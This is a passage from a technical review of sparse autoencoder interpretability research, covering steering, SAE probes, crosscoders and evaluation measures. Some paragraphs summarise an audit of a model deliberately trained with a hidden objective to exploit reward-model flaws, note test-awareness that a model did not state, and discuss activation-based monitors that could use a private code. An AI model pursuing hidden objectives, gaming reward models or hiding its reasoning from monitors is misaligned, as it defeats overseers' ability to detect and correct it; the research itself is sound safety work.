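Before selection, agreement was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, and theirs is the only one of the six coefficients in that column that clearly differs from zero. The downward trend is uncertain because each row covers only 15 SAEs, spread over three language models. The trend suggests that interpretability scores may better predict which SAEs steer well when the SAEs are sparser, but it doesn't show that sparser SAEs steer better.

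The test itself probably produces some of the agreement. The judge looks for the concept named in the latent's description, so if that description is wrong, both of the latent's scores will tend to be low.

Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering latents, but their data don't establish this. They compared the steering scores of the selected latents with the average interpretability of the whole SAE, so the selected latents could be easier or harder to describe than the rest. The result does show that an SAE's average interpretability score is a poor predictor of how well its best latents steer.

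One likely reason is that the interpretability score doesn't measure how a latent's direction affects the rest of the model. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a latent's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model, which fits this explanation.

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts* found a similar gap in a small robot experiment. The researchers trained SAEs on a model that controls a robot and used the latents associated with success to choose between candidate actions. The chosen actions scored much higher on those latents than random choices, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, the same as with random choices. Without this selection, it succeeded in three of four. Four episodes are too few to establish much, but they illustrate how a latent can be associated with success without being a useful target.

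### Detecting a known concept

Developers can use probes to detect, for example, whether a user is asking for help with a crime. An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to every entry of the activation. A probe built on an SAE can instead use a few latents, each of which might stand for a relevant concept. Researchers hoped such probes would need less data and be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

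Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets, mostly with Gemma-2-9B and Gemma Scope SAEs. The tasks included predicting whether a headline appeared on the front page and whether one sentence follows from another. For each SAE probe, they found the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, then fitted a logistic regression to those latents. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations.

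With so many methods, some SAE probe will beat the others on some datasets by luck. To avoid rewarding luck, the researchers selected whichever method did best on validation data and then tested it on new data. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options.

With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probes scored best in validation on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them as an option slightly lowered performance on the test data. They also gave no benefit on average when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class much rarer than the other. When the researchers flipped some of the training labels, some of the validation labels were wrong too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and still found no advantage for the SAE probe.

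SAE probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One dataset asks whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A latent described as responding to mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on it. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in other languages, and the latent fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French. The description was accurate for English text, but anyone who took it to cover the concept in any language would expect the latent to work in French.

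One result changed considerably with the choice of baseline. An earlier experiment at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. Once the researchers added ordinary probes that could also use the whole prompt, the SAE probes' win rate dropped to 8.7%.

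In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published similar results on detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat model, a task closer to AI safety. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's refusal. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The test set came from different sources than the training set, and used different jailbreaks and different ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

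An ordinary linear probe generalised better than the sparse probes. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a probe with only a few latents has less room to learn accidental patterns. The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC above 0.99 even on the new jailbreaks, and the best single latent did clearly worse. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but they lost more accuracy than the linear probe on the new ones. Further training the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

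### How much of the failure comes from sparsity

Sparsity explains part of these results. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes did worse when they used SAEs with a lower L0 or fewer latents, while dictionary size made little difference. They therefore used the SAEs with the highest L0 available for most of their experiments. Ordinary probes still did better, so a low L0 cannot explain the whole failure.

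Another part comes from information the SAE loses. To measure this, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. This probe could use every active latent, so any loss had to come from the dictionary rather than from limiting the probe to a few latents. On familiar kinds of data, its AUC was only about 0.002 lower than a probe's on the original activations. On the new jailbreaks, it was 0.048 lower for the original SAE and 0.039 lower for the SAE further trained on chat data. Some of this loss may still be due to sparsity, since allowing more active latents would reduce the reconstruction error.

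The remaining explanations concern what the latents represent. Smith and colleagues suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help a sparse probe. The SAE may also have missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly. Or it may represent accidental patterns as cleanly as real ones, so that limiting a probe to a few latents does not favor the real ones. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these explanations and say that the data are not enough to separate them.

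Readers of both studies questioned whether such tests are fair to SAEs. A linear probe is trained on labels and can use the whole activation, while an SAE learns its latents without any information about what people will want to detect. The model may also have a concept close to harmful intent whose boundary differs slightly from the one the labellers used. A latent that captured the model's concept perfectly would then score worse than a probe trained on the labels, even though the latent would describe the model more faithfully. One reader proposed predicting the model's later behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse.

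This objection limits what the results show about faithfulness, but not about usefulness. Someone made a similar comment on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post by Kantamneni and Engels. One respondent accepted that SAEs might capture the model's concepts instead of the ones people want, but replied that this would make them much less useful in practice.

The probing results also count against the common practice of choosing SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs generally had lower reconstruction error at the same L0, but any improvement in probing was too small to be statistically significant.

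### Concepts that only look new

Sparsity can also mislead researchers about how two models differ. A crosscoder is a dictionary that two models share, and researchers have used it to study what changes when developers turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into a chat model. Each latent has a single strength $f_j$ on any given token but two directions, one that helps reconstruct the base model's activation and one that helps reconstruct the chat model's. If a latent's base direction has almost no length, the latent appears to represent something that only the chat model has.

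Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many of these apparently new concepts were also present in the base model. The cause was the L1 penalty used to train the crosscoder:

$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| \right)$$

The penalty creates false differences in two ways. The first is shrinkage, which L1 also causes in ordinary SAEs. Suppose both models represent a concept in the same direction, with a strength of 3 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. If the penalty reduces each contribution by 0.5, the chat model's falls to 2.5 and the base model's to zero. The latent now looks exclusive to the chat model, even though the base model also represents the concept, but more weakly.

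The second is decoupling, in which a concept that both models share gets two separate latents. Suppose the concept has a strength of 1 in each model. A shared latent adds $\lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda$ to the loss. Separate latents for the base and chat models add $\lambda + \lambda$, the same amount, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent. Someone who looks only at the chat model's latent will conclude that chat training created the concept.

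To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues checked how much of a supposedly chat-only latent was present in the base model. They took the latent's chat direction and calculated the scale at which it best accounted for the base model's activations. If the base model lacks the concept, that scale should be close to zero.

They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty to push weak base directions to zero. It also limits how many latents can be active, so training favours one shared latent over two separate ones. This greatly reduced both problems. The remaining chat-specific latents were easier to interpret and included ones for false information, personal questions and different reasons for refusing a request.

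Both crosscoders were sparse, so the errors came from using L1 as a substitute for L0, not from keeping few latents active. Describing when these latents fire would not have revealed the mistake, since they could be easy to name and still belong to both models.

### Finding problems nobody was looking for

Probing requires someone to choose and label a concept first. SAEs should be more likely to help when nobody knows what to look for, because they produce candidate concepts without needing labels. Both probing studies found their most encouraging results for SAEs in this setting.

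Smith and colleagues took harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. Among the SAE latents that best separated the two, they found one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have detected question marks instead of harm. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before running their main experiments. The SAEs therefore contributed to the linear probe's excellent results by helping to clean its training data.

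Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human texts more often ended with a space.

Researchers found a latent that fired on ungrammatical text in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, including many sentences labelled as grammatical. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the models' majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the sentences where the original label seemed wrong, a classifier using only this latent agreed with the majority more often than a probe with 128 latents, which in turn did better than an ordinary probe. A classifier with a single latent probably has less room to learn from wrong labels. But all three classifiers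 had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the single latent must have done worse on sentences that were labelled correctly.

SAEs were not necessary for these discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their ordinary probe for distinguishing human from ChatGPT text on 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it also responded most to punctuation. The ordinary grammar probe also picked out mislabelled sentences. But Kantamneni and Engels say that existing tools for browsing SAE latents made the work much easier. They also expect the ordinary method to miss a fault that is only the second or third strongest pattern in a dataset, because the method produces one direction while an SAE offers many.

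Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of search into a general method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. They train an SAE on numerical representations of texts and select latents that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. A language model then describes each selected latent, and researchers can test the description as a hypothesis on other texts. On real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the alternatives they tried.

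This is a success for sparse latents, but it is weak evidence that they are faithful to a model's computation. A latent only has to pick out a pattern in the texts that people can check for themselves, whether or not any language model uses that pattern. Smith and colleagues make the same point about their own use of SAEs, noting that someone could debug a dataset with one model's SAEs and then use the data to train a probe on another model.

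Finding a fault in a model is a harder test. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective. They first taught it about flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also showed other behaviours that it had been taught reward models favour, even though its training had never rewarded them.

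Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found the objective, using methods that included SAEs, adversarial prompts and searches of the training data. The team that failed could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

The audit shows that people can use latents in a successful investigation of a model. The three successful teams also had the training data, which was a valuable source of clues, so we can't tell how much the latents contributed. Four teams are also too few to separate the effect of the tools from that of the people using them. A better test of SAEs would compare similar teams with the same access, except that only some could use latents.

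### Changes of priority at two laboratories

After its probing experiments and similar results elsewhere, the Google DeepMind team made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. Smith and colleagues kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour, but argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it would be easier to find tasks on which they beat simpler methods. They advised people still working on SAEs to spend much less effort on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity and more on understanding the faults that limit SAEs in practice.

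By December 2025, the team had gone further, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described its move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards solving specific safety problems, with experiments to measure progress.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team previously aimed mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It made this change partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Developers also need to investigate why models have misbehaved,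 such as when they attacked real computer systems.

Lindsey thinks it is more tractable to translate a model's internal activity into text than to explain its mechanisms completely. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this translation with two copies of the language model under study. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Reinforcement learning trains both to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.

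A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in ordinary text, so it has no L0 and no dictionary of latents to name. Researchers used one to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was treating a situation as a test, although it had not written this. On a benchmark in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the autoencoder did better than those using other methods and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

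Like a small number of latents, readable text does not guarantee faithfulness. Training rewards the descriptions only for helping to rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code, as the selectors and predictors in rationale models sometimes do. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their audit findings with independent methods. Some of Anthropic's monitors for deployed models are already based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

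## Measures that come closer to understanding than a count

L0 takes almost no work to measure, because an SAE produces it every time it runs. Researchers have proposed other measures that test more of what a reader needs, such as whether a latent has a single meaning and whether it fires whenever it should. All of them take more work than counting, and a dictionary can score well on any of them without matching the model's computation.

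### Description length

L0 ignores the size of the dictionary, so picking 16 latents out of a million counts the same as picking 16 out of a thousand. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose counting bits instead. Suppose someone uses an SAE as a code for sending a model's activations to a friend. For each token, the message has to specify which latents are active and how strongly. With $D$ latents in the dictionary and $B$ bits for each strength, its length is at most about

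$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

The sender also has to transmit the decoder, but only once, so its length matters little for a large dataset.

A sparser dictionary can need a longer description than a denser one with the same reconstruction error. For example, one dictionary might activate 20 of its 4,096 latents per token, while another activates 16 of its 1,048,576. Identifying an active latent takes 12 bits in the first and 20 bits in the second. If each activation strength takes another 7 bits, the description takes 20 × (7 + 12) = 380 bits per token for the first dictionary and 16 × (7 + 20) = 432 bits for the second.

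This rules out the useless extreme in which every possible activation has its own latent. For GPT-2, a public SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 needs about 1,405 bits per token, while sending the activation's 768 entries directly needs 5,376. A dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens would have an L0 of 1 but would need about 2,006 bits by the same formula. The paper gives 13,993 because it multiplies two terms that the formula adds. The comparison makes the SAE look better than it is, because the SAE loses some information while the other two codes lose none.

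In less extreme cases, the formula rarely ranks dictionaries differently from L0, because doubling the dictionary adds only one bit per active latent. A dictionary that activated 10 latents would have a shorter description than one that activated 20, unless it had more than about 2 billion latents.

A more exact version uses how often each latent fires. A latent that is active with probability $p$ needs on average

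$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits to report as on or off. Suppose two independent on-off features are each present on 20% of inputs. A dictionary with one latent for each has an L0 of 0.40 and needs 1.44 bits per input. Adding a third latent for the combination, so that no two latents are ever active together, lowers L0 to 0.36 but raises the description length to 1.51 bits. A sparsity penalty favours the extra latent and description length does not. If the features occurred together on 15% of inputs, the extra latent would be worthwhile, because the description would shrink to 1.18 bits.

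Minimizing description length does not always prevent absorption. In the earlier example where "short" takes over from "starts with S", the merged dictionary needs 0.90 bits and the correct one 1.01. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest a hierarchical code, which encodes a specific latent such as "bird" only when the general one, "animal", is active. With this code, the correct dictionary needs 0.88 bits, slightly fewer than the merged one.

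A short code can also be unreadable. A compressed text file is shorter than the original, but nobody can read part of it without decoding it. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require "independent additivity", meaning that the explanation of several latents together is the sum of their separate explanations. Without it, a reader would have to study combinations of latents, which are far too numerous. An ordinary SAE decoder meets the requirement in one sense, since each latent adds its own direction whatever the others do. But this doesn't guarantee that a latent's meaning stays fixed, because the dense latents that seemed to change meaning between passages also had this kind of decoder.

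To test the measure, the researchers trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared settings that gave the same error. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits, and wide ones with a low L0 learned whole digits that looked like training examples. The dictionary with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits could share. This result is encouraging, but the researchers judged the latents by eye and didn't test whether other people understood them better.

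Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, also counted the bits needed to encode the information that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, along with a share of the bits needed to encode the dictionary itself. They used the measure to compare SAEs with dictionaries whose units are blocks of several directions. Identifying 8 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 64 bits. If each block has four directions, an SAE of the same size might activate 32 latents out of 4,000, and identifying those takes about 265 bits. On activations from the vision model DINOv3, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions.

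Blocks can keep together a feature that SAEs split up. In an older image classifier, a single block covered curves of every orientation, while each SAE latent responded to a narrow range of angles. The SAE's L0 partly reflects how finely it has divided such features. However, understanding a block means understanding a small region of activation space, which may be harder than understanding one direction.

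Like L0, description length does not account for how the model uses its activations. In the earlier example of red and blue squares and circles, four latents for the combinations need 3.2 bits if all four are equally common, and separate latents for colours and shapes need 4. The combinations therefore score better even if the model treats colour and shape separately. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, also point out that latents trained for reconstruction may have little effect on the model's output. Developers could shorten a description by tolerating more error, so comparisons need a fixed tolerance. Fel and colleagues set theirs by checking how much error image classification and other tasks could withstand.

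Most of the compute goes into training a separate SAE for each setting, which the decoder-projection method for estimating L0 also requires. Calculating the SAEs' description lengths then takes little compute and needs no human or language-model judge.

### Finding the passage that doesn't belong

Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested latents without describing them in words (*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, an earlier version of *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations*). A judge sees five short passages. The latent fires on four of them at roughly similar strength, and the tokens it fires on are highlighted. The fifth is an intruder with random tokens highlighted. The judge has to pick out the intruder, and guessing succeeds 20% of the time.

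This can expose a latent that is rarely active but has several unrelated meanings, because its four passages would have little in common. A latent can also score well if people recognise its pattern but struggle to put it into words.

Paulo and Belrose acted as the human judges for 56 latents from SAEs with an L0 of 32, trained on a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the latent fired most strongly. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and about one in seven scored below 30%.

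The language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the latents similarly, with a correlation of 0.85 between its scores and the human ones. Two human judges had a correlation of 0.87 on a set of 40 latents, though with only three to five questions per latent. People mostly scored higher than the model, so it probably wasn't relying on patterns that people can't see. However, the human judges had designed the test, so they may not represent other readers.

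A variant of the test showed that meaning can change with activation strength, which L0 ignores. All five passages activated the latent, but one did so at a different strength from the rest. When four came from the latent's strongest activations and the fifth from its weakest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time. If strength made no difference to meaning, the model should have done little better than the 20% expected from guessing.

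Omitting descriptions removes some of the noise in automated scores, but perhaps not most of it. When van der Ben and colleagues changed the language model that wrote the descriptions, detection scores for individual latents stayed fairly consistent, with intraclass correlations of 0.75 and 0.85 on their two models. The scores changed far more when they drew new random examples. The intruder test also depends on random draws of examples, so it needs many questions per latent.

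A latent that detects a single word should pass the test easily, because that word is highlighted in four passages and random words are highlighted in the fifth. The test therefore needs a randomised language model as a baseline, just as automated scores do. The study also used only one value of L0, so it can't show whether sparser dictionaries do better.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the test to SAEs for Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. Of 141 latents, 61 beat chance at the 5% significance level, compared with about seven expected by luck alone. In an earlier comparison, the researchers had found almost no clearly interpretable latents among those that fired often. This is a little evidence that latents that fire rarely are easier to interpret, but it doesn't show that lowering L0 makes latents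 easier to interpret.

Claude answered 50 questions per latent, which gets expensive for a dictionary with millions of latents. Paulo and Belrose also tried a much cheaper method, in which a small embedding model checks whether passages that activate a latent resemble one another, but its scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.48. Testing a sample of latents is a more promising way to save money. An unweighted average over the sample gives minor latents as much influence as major ones, but dominance-weighted scores address this problem.

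### Whether a latent fires when it should

The intruder test is unlikely to reveal absorption, because it doesn't check whether the latent should have fired on the one passage where it didn't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, look for passages on which a latent should fire but doesn't. They give a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and ask it to write ten new ones like them. Sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which the latent fires.

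They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents and an L0 of 107, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Most of the latents they could test did well. But of the 1,347 with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth. A latent like these that appeared to represent harmful requests could be easy to name and still miss most of them.

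A low score might just mean that the language model wrote bad examples. To check this, people rated passages without knowing where they came from. They judged 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. This suggests that bad examples probably didn't cause most of the failures.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries: 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. At a fixed dictionary size, SAEs with a higher L0 were slightly more sensitive. Both trends are consistent with absorption, which is more common in large dictionaries and at low L0.

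The averages cover only part of each dictionary. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely to provide 15 examples and those that often stopped firing when the surrounding text was cut. In the SAEs with a million latents, these exclusions removed 79% of the sample. The excluded latents include rare ones, which large dictionaries are supposed to add.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ACTIVE BUDGET CAN KILL SENSITIVITY*, studied rare latents in TopK SAEs for GPT-2. They paraphrased texts and checked whether the latents active on the original stayed active. Under TopK, a latent can drop out because other latents now score higher, even if its own score has barely changed.

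The researchers varied $k$ and dictionary size separately. For latents that fired on 0.5% to 5% of activations, increasing $k$ from 32 to 64 to 128 reduced average sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.591 to 0.497. Changing the dictionary size between 3,072 and 12,288 latents made little difference. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, so anyone choosing by reconstruction error alone would have picked the SAEs with the least reliable rare latents.

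Most of the losses were near the cut-off. Active latents with scores just above it dropped out after 94.1% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. In one case, a latent ranked 128th, the last rank TopK kept, fell to 155th after a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content.

This appears to contradict the finding that a higher L0 improves sensitivity, but the two studies measured different things. Tian and colleagues built their tests mainly from a latent's strongest activations and averaged over the latents that passed their filter. Huang and colleagues included every activation, however weak, and a larger $k$ admits weaker ones, which are the most likely to disappear when the wording changes. Huang and colleagues also averaged the model's activations over each text before applying the SAE, whereas readers usually look at latents token by token.

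Huang and colleagues then changed the training to keep the latents active on a text ranked above their closest competitors on its paraphrase. On texts they had not used to develop the method, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555, and reconstruction was almost as good as before. The method did not help on Gemma-2-9B. They leave open whether the more stable latents are also easier to understand.

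A latent that fires on every text gets a perfect sensitivity score, so sensitivity has to be combined with a test of whether the latent also fires where it shouldn't. Some latents may also represent wording that a paraphrase removes, in which case they should stop firing. The sensitivity test takes moderate resources, either one request to a language model per latent or one set of paraphrases for a whole dictionary.

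### Agreement with concepts that people have labelled

In the tests so far, the concepts covered depend on the SAE. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) start from concepts that people have labelled in images, such as the colour of a bird's wings or the presence of a car. For each concept, they find up to three latents whose combined firing best matches the labels. Larger dictionaries match more labels by chance, so they subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

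A latent can match a label for the wrong reason. One that matched "sports ball" fired most strongly on four tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. The researchers therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. They changed a bird's breast from solid to spotted, for example, or removed an umbrella from a street scene. Their score is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

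where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the change in how often the latents for the added attribute fire, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed one. If the "spotted" latents fire on 20% of pictures before the edit and 70% after it, while the "solid" latents fall from 80% to 40%, the score is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9.

The score dropped to nearly zero for untrained SAEs and random activations. An existing measure of how consistently a latent responds to similar images barely distinguished these from trained SAEs. The edits had a limited effect on latents for other attributes, which switched on or off in 12% of cases for street and household scenes and 21% for birds.

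Dictionaries ranged from 128 to 4,096 latents. With TopK SAEs for the vision model CLIP, larger dictionaries matched the bird labels better up to 2,048 latents, but their scores on the edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, scores for most designs declined beyond 512 to 1,024 latents. Judging these SAEs only by matched labels would therefore favour dictionaries that respond less well to changes in the concepts. The decline was milder with a second vision model, and some designs did best with 2,048 latents or more. All of these dictionaries are small compared with those used in language-model research, so the results can't show which size is best for language models.

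The researchers also varied the number of active latents in dictionaries of 1,024. Matching was generally best with 16 to 32 active and worsened above that. Results on the edited pairs were less regular, but the best scores also fell in this range. Moderate sparsity helped, but cutting the number to 8 brought no further benefit.

The result depends on what people chose to label. Three of the four pictures that most strongly activated the latents for "orange upperparts" lacked that label because the orange was on the underside. The latents had learned the colour but not its position, and no label covered that broader concept. A latent for a concept nobody had labelled wouldn't raise the score, however important it was to the model. Developers could also raise the score by training an SAE on the labels, which would make it match people's labels better without making it more faithful. The test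 changes the picture, not the latents, so it doesn't show whether the model uses them.

Creating the data takes a lot of work because it requires labelled images, an image generator and people to check the edits. Reviewers rejected 36% of 2,504 edits to everyday scenes that had passed an automatic check, mostly because the object had not been fully removed. Other researchers can easily reuse the finished pairs, but a new set of concepts requires new pairs.

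### Matching the measure to the purpose

None of these studies measured whether people find more of a model's mistakes when its latents score better. There is still good reason to use sensitivity for this purpose, because if a latent for harmful requests fails to activate on a fifth of them, its inactivity is weak evidence that a request is safe.

Compact proofs, one of the methods that Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess, might eventually provide a formal test for prediction. A researcher turns an explanation of a model into a proof that the model's accuracy is at least a certain value. A better explanation gives a higher guaranteed accuracy or a shorter proof. Nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for large models, so the table lists methods that researchers can use now.

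| Purpose | Measure | What sparsity adds | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what the active latents represent | Intruder test for latents; description length for choosing a dictionary | Fewer latents to look up on each token | Dozens of language-model questions per latent; one trained SAE per setting |
| Predicting the model's output | Forward simulation by people; circuits compared at matched fidelity | Fewer parts to combine, which helps most when time is short | Paid participants; a circuit search for each behaviour |
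| Finding errors | Sensitivity, then trials in which people look for known faults | A shorter list to check, which may omit a small but important influence | Generated texts for each latent; paid participants |
| Intervening on the model | Paired inputs to check what a latent tracks, then edits to the latent itself; Jacobian matching and adversarial ablation for replacement layers and circuits | Fewer parts to change, if the omitted ones don't affect the result | Labelled data and checked pairs; extra model runs for every edit |
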